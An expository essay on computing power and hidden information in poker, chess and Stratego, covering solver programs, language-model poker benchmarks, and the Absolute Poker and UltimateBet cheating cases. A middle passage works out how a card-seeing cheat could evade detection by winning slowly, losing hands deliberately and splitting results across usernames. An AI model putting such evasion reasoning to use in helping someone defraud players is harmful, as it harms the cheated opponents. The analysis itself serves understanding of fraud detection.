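In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved the limit game without grouping any cards. They removed only exact duplicates, such as hands that differ only in which suit is which, which left 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> decision points. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad can return as soon as it proves useful. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* reports that the computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days, or nearly 8 million core-hours (a core-hour is one hour's work by one processor core).

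Cepheus ended up with an exploitability of about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, the researchers imagined an opponent who knows the best possible reply to Cepheus and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After about 61 million hands, this opponent would still have about a one-in-20 chance of not being ahead.

The calculation also settled some arguments among players. The dealer's seat is worth between 8.8 and 9.0 big blinds per 100 hands, likely in part because the dealer acts second in every round after the first and so sees the opponent's move before deciding. Players had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by matching the big blind instead of raising, which Cepheus does 0.06% of the time.

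### Calculating during play

During play, Cepheus only looks up a stored strategy. No computer could store such a strategy for the no-limit game, so programs at first solved a simplified version with about 10<sup>14</sup> situations and treated each real situation as the nearest one they had solved. Claudico, one of these programs, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that an opponent who knew the exact probabilities with which three other such programs acted could win at least 330 big blinds per 100 hands from each of them. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

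Chess programs avoid storing a complete strategy by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reach. This is harder in poker because the value of a situation depends on how the players got there. In the clairvoyance game, for example, whether a call is profitable depends on how often the bettor bluffs. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that the best strategy for one part of such a game can depend on parts that the players never reach.

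DeepStack gets around this by keeping two lists during each hand. One gives the probability that DeepStack itself would hold each possible pair of cards after acting as it has. The other gives the amount the opponent could expect to win with each pair. Each time DeepStack must act, it uses CFR to work out a new strategy that allows the opponent no more than the listed amount with any pair. It looks only a few actions ahead, considers only a few bet sizes, and uses a neural network to estimate what each pair would be worth beyond that point. The researchers trained the network on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack could then finish each calculation in under five seconds on a single gaming graphics card.

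Late in 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. Over 44,852 hands, it won 49 big blinds per 100 hands, which was more than four standard errors above zero. Professionals consider a margin of 5 sizable. But the opposition was uneven. The players had described themselves as professionals, only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and only the top three received prizes. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won an estimated 39 big blinds per 100 hands, and its margin was statistically significant against ten of them.

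Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition in January 2017, when it played four specialists in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018). Luck alone would produce a margin that large about once in 5,000 such matches. Libratus looked up its moves in the first half of each hand and calculated them in the second half. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) explains that its search always ran to the end of the hand, which required too much computation to use any earlier.

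They developed a search that needs less computation because it stops partway through the hand. The opponent may then choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, so the program has to find a strategy that holds up against all of them. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, used this kind of search in six-player games. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a result against every opponent. Pluribus still won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands in 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Its preparation took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent.

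| Program | Game | Core-hours of computing | Calculation during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Limit, two players | Nearly 8 million | None |
| Libratus (2017) | No-limit, two players | Over 15 million | Second half of each hand, to the end |
| Modicum (2018) | No-limit, two players | About 700 | A limited distance ahead |
| Pluribus (2019) | No-limit, six players | About 12,400 | A limited distance ahead |

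Li, Wang and Huang (2026) give the figure for Libratus in *PokerSkill* and say that DeepStack also needed millions of core-hours. Modicum, which Brown, Sandholm and Amos built to test their method, is the best indication of how much preparation search can replace. It narrowly beat two earlier champion programs whose strategies had taken about 250,000 and 2 million core-hours to prepare. Without search, Modicum's prepared strategy lost to both. A few seconds of calculation per decision therefore made up for several hundred to several thousand times as much preparation.

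Brown gave a much larger figure in a 2024 TED talk, where he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This must be an extrapolation, because even a million core-hours, multiplied by 100,000, would take a single core more than 11 million years. It may still be a fair estimate of what preparation alone would require. CFR's guaranteed error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of passes, so getting very close to equilibrium by preparation alone can take a huge amount of computation. Search instead concentrates computation on the few situations that actually arise.

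### Luck, hidden cards and weak opponents

Even after all this calculation, the outcome of a single hand is almost as uncertain as before. EEJournal's *An unbeatable computer program has finally solved two-player limit Texas hold'em poker* (2015) quotes Michael Bowling, one of the researchers behind Cepheus, telling reporters that they were not claiming it would win money on every hand. Even a large edge takes many hands to show. Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by 1 big blind per 100 hands needs over a million hands of the limit game to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

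Results vary more in the no-limit game. The figures from the DeepStack match imply a standard deviation of about 25 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, a professional with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would need nearly 700,000 hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. Even a player with DeepStack's much larger margin would need about 7,000.

Researchers can reduce the number of hands they need by subtracting some of the luck. The standard technique, AIVAT, uses an estimate of what each hand is worth in each situation. When a lucky card raises a player's expected winnings by two big blinds, AIVAT subtracts two big blinds from that player's result. It also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the researchers know. These corrections average zero, so they don't favor either side. They cut the standard deviation in the DeepStack match by 85%, equivalent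 to playing about 44 times as many hands.

The calculation also doesn't reveal the opponent's cards. DeepStack doesn't even estimate which cards the opponent is likely to hold. It only makes sure that no pair the opponent could hold would let them win too much. If an opponent could see its cards, DeepStack would lose however well it calculated, for the same reason that the uninformed player loses in the clairvoyance game.

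The equilibrium strategy also gives up profit against weak opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Alberta researchers ran Cepheus against their own earlier programs, many of which were highly exploitable. All but the oldest lost to it by less than 3.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Cepheus profits when an opponent makes a bad move, but not when the opponent makes reasonable moves in the wrong proportions.

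Slumbot, a program that looks up its moves in a stored strategy, shows how much profit this can miss. An opponent that knew the exact probabilities behind the 2016 version's moves could win at least 402 big blinds per 100 hands from it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that GTO Wizard AI, a program that stays close to equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponent, beat Slumbot by only 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in a 2022 match. The comparison is rough because Slumbot may have changed between the two tests, but the opponent that knew Slumbot's strategy won about 20 times as much, using a simple calculation that ignored any later bets.

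Human players usually have to infer an opponent's strategy from past hands, and private cards make this difficult. In *Synergistic Information Processing Encrypts Strategic Reasoning in Poker* (2018), Frey, Albino and Williams studied 1.75 million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em played online. They measured how much a player's actions depended on the player's own cards, on the opponent's bets, and on the two in combination. Winning and losing players used similar amounts of information, but winners relied more on the combination, responding differently to the same bet depending on their own cards.

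A player who responds to the combination of their cards and their opponent's bets is hard to read. Suppose a player raises with strong cards after a small bet and with weak cards after a large one, and otherwise calls. If strong and weak cards are equally common, an observer who sees only the bets finds that the player raises half the time after either size. The rule is completely regular, but nobody can detect it without seeing the cards. Frey and colleagues compare the cards to the private key that protects an encrypted message. In their data, winners respond to the combination of cards and bets more than losers do. The data don't show how much of the winners' profit comes from being hard to read, because using both kinds of information also improves play in other ways.

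### General language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn mainly from text, including much writing about poker, rather than by solving the game. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and other models of its time on 11,000 solved poker decisions and found that all of them fell short of the best play. Training on such decisions improved the models considerably.

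Early in 2026, Provost and colleagues at the poker-training company GTO Wizard ran the most informative of the later tests. They had 14 language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's program, and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The models received a written account of each hand and could not use calculators or other tools. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released less than three years earlier, lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand.

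In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested newer models against the same opponent, again over at least 5,000 hands. They also gave the models rules written by experienced players. Before each decision, an ordinary program described the situation, selected the relevant rules and listed a few reasonable actions. The model then chose one of those actions.

| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI |
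|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −13.2 |
| Expert rules alone, always taking the first listed action | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 alone | −16.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | −20.4 |
| Folding at every opportunity | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | −136.2 |

The rules cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half without changing the model or showing it any hidden cards. It had mainly lacked a reliable method for applying what it already knew. Li and colleagues observe that models can explain the right principles but often apply the wrong one when playing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* likewise reports a gap between models' reasoning and their actions. Models also make more basic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the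 same suit.

The improved models still relied on computing indirectly. Their program solved nothing during play, but the people who wrote its rules had studied the output of solvers. The models are also slow. GPT-5.3 took 446 hours to play 5,000 hands, more than five minutes per hand.

By this measure, the best models alone are roughly as good as Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker championship in 2018, and with expert rules they seem to be better. The comparison is indirect, since Slumbot's figure comes from a separate match. The models are still clearly weaker than the best specialized program. Without the rules, GPT-5.5 lost by a margin similar to that of the human specialists who lost to Libratus, but they faced a different program, so the similar margins don't show that the model plays as well as they do.

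Other tests are less informative because they only compare the models with one another. Given enough hands, they can rank the models, but they cannot show how far the models are from a specialized program. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament among nine models. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* gives its length as 3,799 hands, which is too few to separate players of similar strength. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 ranked highest.

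In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, won an average of 1.5 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. If results varied as much as they did in the DeepStack match, luck would typically move a 100-hand average by about 2.5 big blinds per hand, so this difference is no evidence that the small model plays better.

Even the larger tests may understate how easily the models can be exploited. When GPT-5.3 reraised an opening bet, it almost always held one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold. Provost and colleagues point out that their program, GTO Wizard AI, doesn't adapt to the player it faces and so doesn't exploit such habits. An opponent who studied a model's play could probably win more from it than GTO Wizard AI did.

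## Cheating in poker and chess: seeing the cards compared with consulting a computer

A poker cheat who sees the other players' cards gains information. A chess cheat who copies a computer program's moves gains the use of its computing power and method, but no hidden information, because both players can already see the whole board. Cheating therefore comes close to the test of raising one input while holding the others fixed. The experiment is rough because cheats and their opponents are not assigned at random, and the cheats who get caught may be the least careful.

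### Absolute Poker and UltimateBet

The two best-known cases of online players seeing hidden cards took place at Absolute Poker and UltimateBet, which came under the same owner in 2006. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, a regulator on Mohawk territory near Montreal, licensed both sites. According to Card Player's *KGC Fines Absolute Poker $500,000 for Security Breach*, the commission found that the cheating at Absolute Poker lasted about six weeks from August 14, 2007, and involved seven usernames. A flaw in how the site recorded hands let someone with ties to the company see everyone's cards during play. Card Player says this insider passed the information to accomplices, but HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), which carries a joint investigation by The Washington Post and CBS, says the commission blamed a single cheat who used several names.

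Absolute Poker put the cheat's winnings at $800,000 over 40 days and said it had repaid $1.6 million to players (Gambling Update, *Absolute Poker admits 40 days of ‘unfair playing’, pays back US$1.6m*, 2007). It also said the cheat had not used the tool in every hand, but it refunded players' net losses from all hands against the seven accounts (Vumetric, *Absolute Poker issues update on scandal*, 2007).

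The cheating at UltimateBet lasted much longer. Gaming Intelligence reported that the commission's final decision dated it from June 2003 to December 2007. The cheats used an account called AuditMonster2 to reach hidden software on the site's servers that showed the players' cards, then played from other accounts using that information. In a statement printed in Card Player's *Owner of UltimateBet Confirms Security Breach* (2008), the owner said the software was an old auditing system that the cheats had altered.

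UltimateBet's owner refunded $22.05 million. This is only a rough guide to what the UltimateBet cheats won, since Absolute Poker's refunds were twice the reported winnings of the cheat there. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008) said it had "clear and convincing evidence" that Russell Hamilton, a former World Series of Poker champion, was the main person responsible. His lawyer denied the accusations, and nobody had filed criminal charges when CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008) was updated in June 2009.

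### Estimating the cheats' win rate

These accounts include dates and sums of money but not the number of hands or the size of the blinds, so the win rate in big blinds per 100 hands has to be estimated. The most useful evidence comes from Michael Josem, an Australian computer security expert who analyzed the Absolute Poker hands. He told CBS News that the cheat's results were about 15 standard deviations above the mean, which he compared to winning a one-in-a-million jackpot six times in a row. Under a normal distribution, a result that extreme would be even less likely, equivalent to winning more than eight such jackpots in a row, but the normal distribution is not a reliable guide to poker results so far from the mean.

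The UltimateBet results were similarly improbable. HeraldNet reported that an account called NioNio won $300,000 in a short stretch while rarely losing. According to Consumerist, an Australian player compared the account with others that had played a similar number of hands and found its results less likely than winning a one-in-a-million lottery four days in a row.

Josem's figure gives a rough lower limit for the Absolute Poker win rate. Suppose the cheat played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for all 40 days, which makes 96,000 hands. Suppose also that results varied as much as they did in the DeepStack match, with a standard deviation of 25 big blinds per hand. The standard deviation of the total would then be

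$$25 \times \sqrt{96{,}000} \approx 7{,}700$$

big blinds. Fifteen times that is about 116,000 big blinds, or 121 per 100 hands. The cheat probably played far fewer hands, which would make the rate higher. Over 5,000 hands, it would have to be about 530.

| Player | Opponents | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Professional with a sizable edge | Other players | 5 |
| Libratus | Four specialists | 14.7 |
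| DeepStack | 33 professionals of uneven strength | 49 |
| Absolute Poker cheat, if he played 96,000 hands | Players at the site's highest stakes | About 120 |
| Absolute Poker cheat, if he played 5,000 hands | Players at the site's highest stakes | About 530 |

This is a poor comparison because the programs played two-player matches under controlled conditions, while the cheat played both cash games and tournaments and could choose his opponents. If results varied half as much per hand, as they might where players start with fewer chips, the estimates would be half as large. Playing four tables at once would allow four times as many hands, which could also halve the lower estimate. Players also investigated these accounts because the accounts were winning so much. But even if the lower estimate were eight times too high, the cheat would still have matched Libratus.

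The cheats' opponents also didn't know they were being cheated, which makes seeing hidden cards more valuable. In the $100 clairvoyance game, an opponent who suspects nothing will call every bet, so the peek costs him $50 a hand instead of the $25 it would cost if he knew about it.

The cheats weren't necessarily bad players who won only because they could see the cards. Todd Witteles, a professional who lost $15,000 to an Absolute Poker account called Greycat, at first thought his opponent was terrible. But calling a large bet with a weak hand is correct when the caller can see that the bettor's hand is weaker. Witteles later told CBS News that someone who could see everybody's cards could be the worst player in the world and still beat the best "just about every time". That may be true over a long session, but seeing an opponent's cards does not reveal the shared cards still to come. A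 player who goes all-in with two aces against two kings before any shared cards appear loses nearly one time in five. The cheat knows who will win only after the last shared card is dealt, as in the clairvoyance game.

A more recent case is even closer to that game. In 2025, United States prosecutors indicted 31 people over poker games that allegedly used altered shuffling machines. According to the summary of the charges in Schneier's *Rigged Poker Games*, the machines read the whole deck and worked out who would have the winning hand, and an accomplice elsewhere then sent this to someone at the table by phone. If the allegations are true, the cheaters at the table did not need to see any hidden cards or calculate anything themselves.

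### How the advantage gave the cheats away

An honest player can respond to an opponent's bets, but not to cards that only the opponent can see. Serge Ravitch, a lawyer and professional player who reviewed thousands of hands, told CBS News that one suspect account always went all-in when its opponent was bluffing and always folded when its opponent had a real hand. In the last stage of a tournament in September 2007, an account named Potripper called an all-in bluff from Marco Johnson. Card Player reported that Johnson had nine-high and Potripper had ten-high. The call was correct, but a player who could not see Johnson's cards would have had little reason to make it.

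Johnson asked the site for a record of the hands, and someone there sent a 65,000-line spreadsheet that included every player's hidden cards. Other players could then check Potripper's decisions against his opponents' cards. The file also showed that someone using an Absolute Poker internet address had been watching the game, according to The Register's *Absolute Poker probed for insider cheating* (2007). The choice of games also made the cheating easier to spot. Ravitch told the Washington Post reporters that only a handful of people played for such high stakes and that they all knew one another.

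A cheat who can see his opponents' cards learns new information in each deal, but he has to hide the same ability in every hand. Like the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, he reveals his secret by using it. Ravitch thought that nobody would have suspected Potripper if he had deliberately lost a few hands.

How much this would cost a cheat depends on what investigators can see. Suppose they see only his winnings, and become suspicious when these are *z* standard deviations above zero. If he wins *w* big blinds per hand on average and the standard deviation per hand is *σ*, he reaches that point after about

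$$n = \left(\frac{z\sigma}{w}\right)^2$$

hands, with total winnings of

$$nw = \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{w}$$

A poker cheat can take more in total before anyone notices if he wins more slowly. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 big blinds per hand and a player comes under suspicion when his winnings reach five standard deviations above break-even. A cheat who wins 500 big blinds per 100 hands can then play only 625 hands before he is suspected, and takes 3,125 big blinds. One who wins 50 per 100 can play 62,500 hands and takes 31,250, which is ten times the total at a tenth of the hourly income. A cheat who wins 5 per 100 would look like a good professional for millions of hands, but he would earn no more per hand than an honest professional could.

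If investigators can also see the cards, moderate winnings are not enough to protect a poker cheat who sees his opponents' hands. He must also sometimes fold the better hand and sometimes call a bet with the worse one, as a player without that information would. Each of these decisions costs him money, and if he played exactly as he would have without the information, he would gain nothing from it.

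The UltimateBet cheats made some attempt to hide. The owner's statement says they did not use their advantage in every session, and Gaming Intelligence reports that their 23 accounts went through 117 usernames. Changing names splits a long winning record into shorter ones that look less remarkable. If a cheat is 10 standard deviations ahead overall and divides the hands evenly among 100 names, he will average only about one standard deviation ahead under each name. The site had also given the accounts VIP status, which exempted them from some of its usual checks. These precautions may help explain why the cheating went on for more than four years, while the cheating at Absolute Poker lasted six weeks. But the NioNio account won so quickly under one name that other players noticed.

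### A few moves from a stronger chess program

In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) measured how much a player gains from a few moves of computer advice. The players were two copies of the chess program Stockfish, set to equal strength. A third copy, at its full rating of 3190, which is above the world champion's, watched the game and could choose a limited number of White's moves. In one example, both players were set to 1500, the level of a solid club player. Without help, White averaged about 0.51 points a game because moving first is a small advantage.

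White gained very little when the helper stepped in at random moments. To time the help better, Keren used a rule based on Stockfish's estimate of White's expected score, adjusted to match how actual games had ended. Before each of White's moves, the helper sampled ten moves that the weaker program might play and ten of its own, then compared the average estimates after each set. If its own moves averaged higher by at least a fixed threshold, the helper chose White's move. Otherwise it let the weaker program play and waited.

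With one intervention allowed, the best threshold was 0.205, so the helper waited until its move would add about a fifth of a point to White's expected score. With three allowed, the threshold rose from 0.133 for the first to 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the last. The helper could use the first on a smaller mistake because it still had two left. Finding these three thresholds took more than a month on a 32-core server. Keren used a faster simulation to find the thresholds for four interventions, then tested them in real games between the programs.

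| Moves chosen by the helper | Average score, random timing | Average score, chosen timing | Gain from chosen timing, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | About 105 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | About 195 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | About 280 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | About 390 |
| 5 | 0.585 | Not tested | – |

One well-timed move raised White's score about twice as much as five random ones. This is because help, like Howard's signals, is worth nothing unless it changes a decision. In many positions the weaker program already chooses a good move, or one nearly as good as the helper's. A game may contain only a few mistakes large enough to affect the result, and random help usually misses them. Keren points out that each additional move adds less to the average score. Much of this is because the score cannot go above 1. In Elo terms, each well-timed move added roughly 100 points, with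 no clear decline up to the fourth.

Waiting longer to step in would gain little over the timing rule. Keren tested a related rule in which the helper could play out the game both ways, stepping in at once or waiting for the next suitable moment, and keep the better result. This added only 0.018 to the average score.

But White received more computing help than "one move" suggests, because the helper analyzed every position to decide when to speak. A player who secretly checks a phone once in a game has to decide alone when to look, and may not recognize the position where help would matter most. Such a player would probably gain less than 100 Elo points, but more than from checking at random if they can tell when a position is critical.

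People would also benefit less from the help. Keren compared games between programs with games between people in which White had reached at least the same expected score by the same move. From these positions, people scored about 0.08 less on average because they more often failed to keep their advantage. Keren suggests subtracting this amount to estimate the effect on human games, which would give White a score of 0.58 for one well-timed move and 0.76 for three. This correction is crude because it comes only from positions where White was already doing well, and subtracting it from the 0.51 that White scores without help would suggest that White is at a disadvantage in an ordinary human game. Nobody has yet tested the method with people on both sides.

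### Computer help in poker

Poker players can also cheat with computing power, by consulting a program or a stored set of solutions during a hand. This is called real-time assistance, and online poker sites generally forbid it. The assisted player doesn't see any hidden cards, but chooses actions using far more calculation than a person could do at the table.

Results from poker programs give some idea of how much a computer's help could be worth. A player who copied every decision of a program as strong as Libratus would win at its rate, which was 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands against specialists. An already strong player would gain less than that from the help, since they would have made some of the winning decisions anyway.

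Assistance of this kind is much harder to detect from winnings. Over the 96,000 hands assumed for the Absolute Poker cheat, a player winning at Libratus's rate would be less than two standard deviations ahead, and about one break-even player in 30 would do as well by luck. The assisted player also has no reason to make calls that only someone who could see the cards would make. Investigators can instead compare the player's decisions with a program's. Keren notes that methods for detecting chess cheats rely heavily on identifying many excellent moves that are hard for a person to find. In poker, an equilibrium strategy often involves choosing at random between actions, so a single choice that matches the program's proves little and the comparison takes many hands.

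In poker, seeing the cards appears to be worth several times as much as copying an excellent program. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate for the cheats who saw the cards depends on an assumed number of hands, and because their opponents were unsuspecting, while Libratus's opponents knew they were playing a program. A fair test would have the same players face both kinds of cheat at the same stakes, without telling them which they faced.

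The chess results cannot be added to this comparison because chess has no hidden cards to see, and a chess score is limited to 1 point per game, while poker winnings depend on the size of the bets. Keren's gains also depend on the large difference in strength between the two programs. They would shrink as the weaker program improved, and a perfect chess player would gain nothing from the helper. A perfect poker player facing other perfect players would also gain nothing from real-time assistance, but could still win a great deal by seeing the opponents' cards.

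## Fog of War chess and Stratego: playing well with most of the board hidden

Fog of War chess and Stratego hide far more information than hold'em, where a player has one of only 1,326 possible pairs of cards. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so a billion or more positions can be consistent with what one player sees. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks before the first move, in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible ways. As in hold'em, neither side starts with an information advantage. In 2024 and 2025, programs beat the top-ranked human at Fog of War chess and the most decorated player in the history of Stratego.

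### Why hidden pieces make good play harder to compute

In ordinary chess, a player can analyze the position on the board and ignore all others. A Fog of War player cannot do this even when she has worked out where every piece is, because her opponent's reply depends on which positions he still thinks are possible. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a bluff that relies on this. White's bishop captures on a square that Black defends. Black could recapture with his queen, but he cannot see where White's queen is. If White's queen is behind the bishop, recapturing would lose his own queen. To judge whether the bluff will work, White has to consider positions with her queen behind the bishop, even though she knows it is elsewhere.

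Black's choice in those positions depends in turn on what he thinks White knows, and so on. This reasoning can connect positions that seem to have nothing in common. Zhang and Sandholm give a pair of positions in which each player has made two moves and all four moves differ between the two, yet a chain of nine steps joins them. One player cannot tell the first position from a second, the other player cannot tell the second from a third, and the chain continues to the last.

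The search methods behind the successful poker programs must account for every possibility that such chains connect. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million possibilities, one for each way of dealing two cards to each player. Fog of War chess can have more than 10<sup>18</sup>, too many for any computer to list during a game. There may be no quick way even to test whether a chain connects two given positions.

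Hidden information also forces players to randomize. A game with no hidden information always has a best strategy that involves no chance, but games with hidden information often don't have one, as Schmid explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). In poker, the deal keeps each hand secret even if a player's strategy is public. Fog of War chess starts from a position that both players know, so the only secrets are the players' own choices. If one player's moves were completely predictable, the opponent would in effect see the whole board, while the predictable player would still see only part of it.

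An ending with only the two kings shows how randomizing protects a player. In ordinary chess this ending is an immediate draw, but in Fog of War chess play continues because a player wins by capturing the enemy king. A king with two adjacent safe squares can still hold the draw by moving to one of them at random and then going back and forth between them. If the other king approaches, it is captured half the time.

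Computer scientists have proved that hidden information makes games harder in general, measuring difficulty by how quickly the work grows as the board gets larger. For chess on larger and larger boards, the time needed to decide whether a player can force a win grows exponentially in the worst case. John Reif showed in 1984 that for two-player games with private information, it can grow doubly exponentially, as in 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of the game. For *n* = 10, 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about a thousand, while 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup> has 309 digits. Roughly, the time grows faster because a player must plan for sets of possible positions instead of single positions, and *m* positions can form 2<sup>*m*</sup> different sets. Gary Peterson and Reif showed in 1979 that if two teammates with separate private information play against a third player, no procedure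 can always determine whether the team can force a win, however long it runs.

These are worst-case results about forced wins, and they do not rule out strong play in a particular game. Schmid notes that an equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game takes only polynomial time to compute, meaning the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. But "size" here counts every possible course of play, and Fog of War chess has an astronomical number of them.

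### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, avoids most of this work by ignoring remote possibilities. Before each move, it lists every position that fits what it has seen. In test games the list averaged about 17,000 positions, because both players work to gain information and the extreme cases almost never arise. That is still too many to analyze in depth, so Obscuro analyzes a random sample of at most a few hundred.

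Obscuro then combines these positions with the analysis saved from its previous move to form a small game. The game includes positions that Obscuro could be in, positions that its opponent might believe they are in, and positions that its opponent might believe Obscuro has not ruled out. Obscuro drops any position further removed. This rule is not guaranteed to work, since a dropped position could matter to the decision, but it keeps enough positions to allow bluffing. Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess could not bluff because they assumed that the opponent could see the whole board.

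Next, Obscuro computes an approximate equilibrium of the small game with a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimization, while enlarging the game by adding moves further ahead. During this expansion, one side follows its current strategy while the other also tries moves outside its strategy, and the two sides alternate roles. The program therefore spends little time on lines that neither side would choose. It estimates the value of each new position with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players see the whole board.

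The two calculations continue in parallel until time runs out. With five seconds per move, the small game grew to about a million positions on average and extended nearly 11 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

Obscuro then chooses its move, randomizing among at most three moves, and only when its strategy appears to be safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. Although randomizing is important, the full program scored 70% against a version that randomized more freely. The probabilities fluctuate during the calculation, so a poor move may still have a nonzero probability when time runs out.

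In 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com by 16 games to 4 while running on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength. Some losses are probably unavoidable. When Obscuro played 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves because one side had left its king open to attack by a queen it could not see. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these short games are consistent with best play, since guarding against every threat would mean giving up too much.

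### What more thinking time added

Zhang and Sandholm also measured the value of computing power directly by giving copies of Obscuro different amounts of time and having them play 10,000-game matches against each other.

| Thinking time per move | Score against a copy with half the time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
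| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 seconds | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

The eight doublings multiply the thinking time by 256 and add about 240 points. Obscuro's score against the top-ranked human corresponds to a lead of 241 points. In that match each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, or about five seconds per move in a game of average length. If the gains in the table carried over to human opponents, Obscuro would have been roughly level with the top-ranked player on a sixteenth of a second per move. The comparison is loose, because a 20-game result is consistent with a true lead from about 45 to 490 points. The thinking times also leave out the time Obscuro needs to list the possible positions.

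Each of the last three doublings added only about a third as much as each of the first three. Ordinary chess programs also gain less from each further doubling, so this pattern does not show that missing information was the cause, even though no amount of thinking reveals the hidden pieces.

Better methods added at least as much as more time. Obscuro scored 85.1% against the best earlier program, which the same two researchers had published in 2021. This is a lead of about 300 points, more than all eight doublings added together. Replacing Stockfish's estimates with a simple count of pieces and visible squares weakened Obscuro by about 260 points, with the original version scoring 81.9% against the altered one. The altered version still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so the new search was valuable without Stockfish's help. However, Stockfish's estimates come from a neural network, so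 some of the gain credited here to better methods came from computation that other people had already done.

### Ataraxos and the cost of learning Stratego

Obscuro's approach would fail in Stratego because no computer could list 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that never makes such a list. Stratego players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two ranks, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

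Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, using one neural network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. When information is hidden, self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as it would in rock-paper-scissors if a program always learned to beat the latest version of itself. Sokota and colleagues prevent this by pulling the strategy toward random play and limiting how far it can change in one step. The pull and the step size both start large and shrink during training, so the program improves quickly at first and then settles.

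A third network, the belief network, predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on games that Ataraxos had played against itself, where the true ranks were known. During a real game, Ataraxos uses this network to generate likely arrangements of the enemy pieces. It tries each candidate move on these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 turns, with the move network choosing for both sides. It then shifts some probability toward the moves that led to the best positions, without departing too far from the move network's original preferences. This takes a little over a second per move on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

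Adding the search to the move network raised Ataraxos's rating by about 120 Elo points, from 2095 to 2218. When the researchers replaced the belief network's predictions with ones based on an opponent who moves at random, the rating was 2148. Better inference about the hidden pieces therefore seems to have provided more than half of the gain, though the margins of error are wide. When they instead removed the limit that keeps the search close to the move network's preferences, the rating dropped to 1733, far below that of the network alone, even though the program used hundreds of times more computation per move. Without the limit, the search had learned to exploit quirks of the move network that other opponents did not share.

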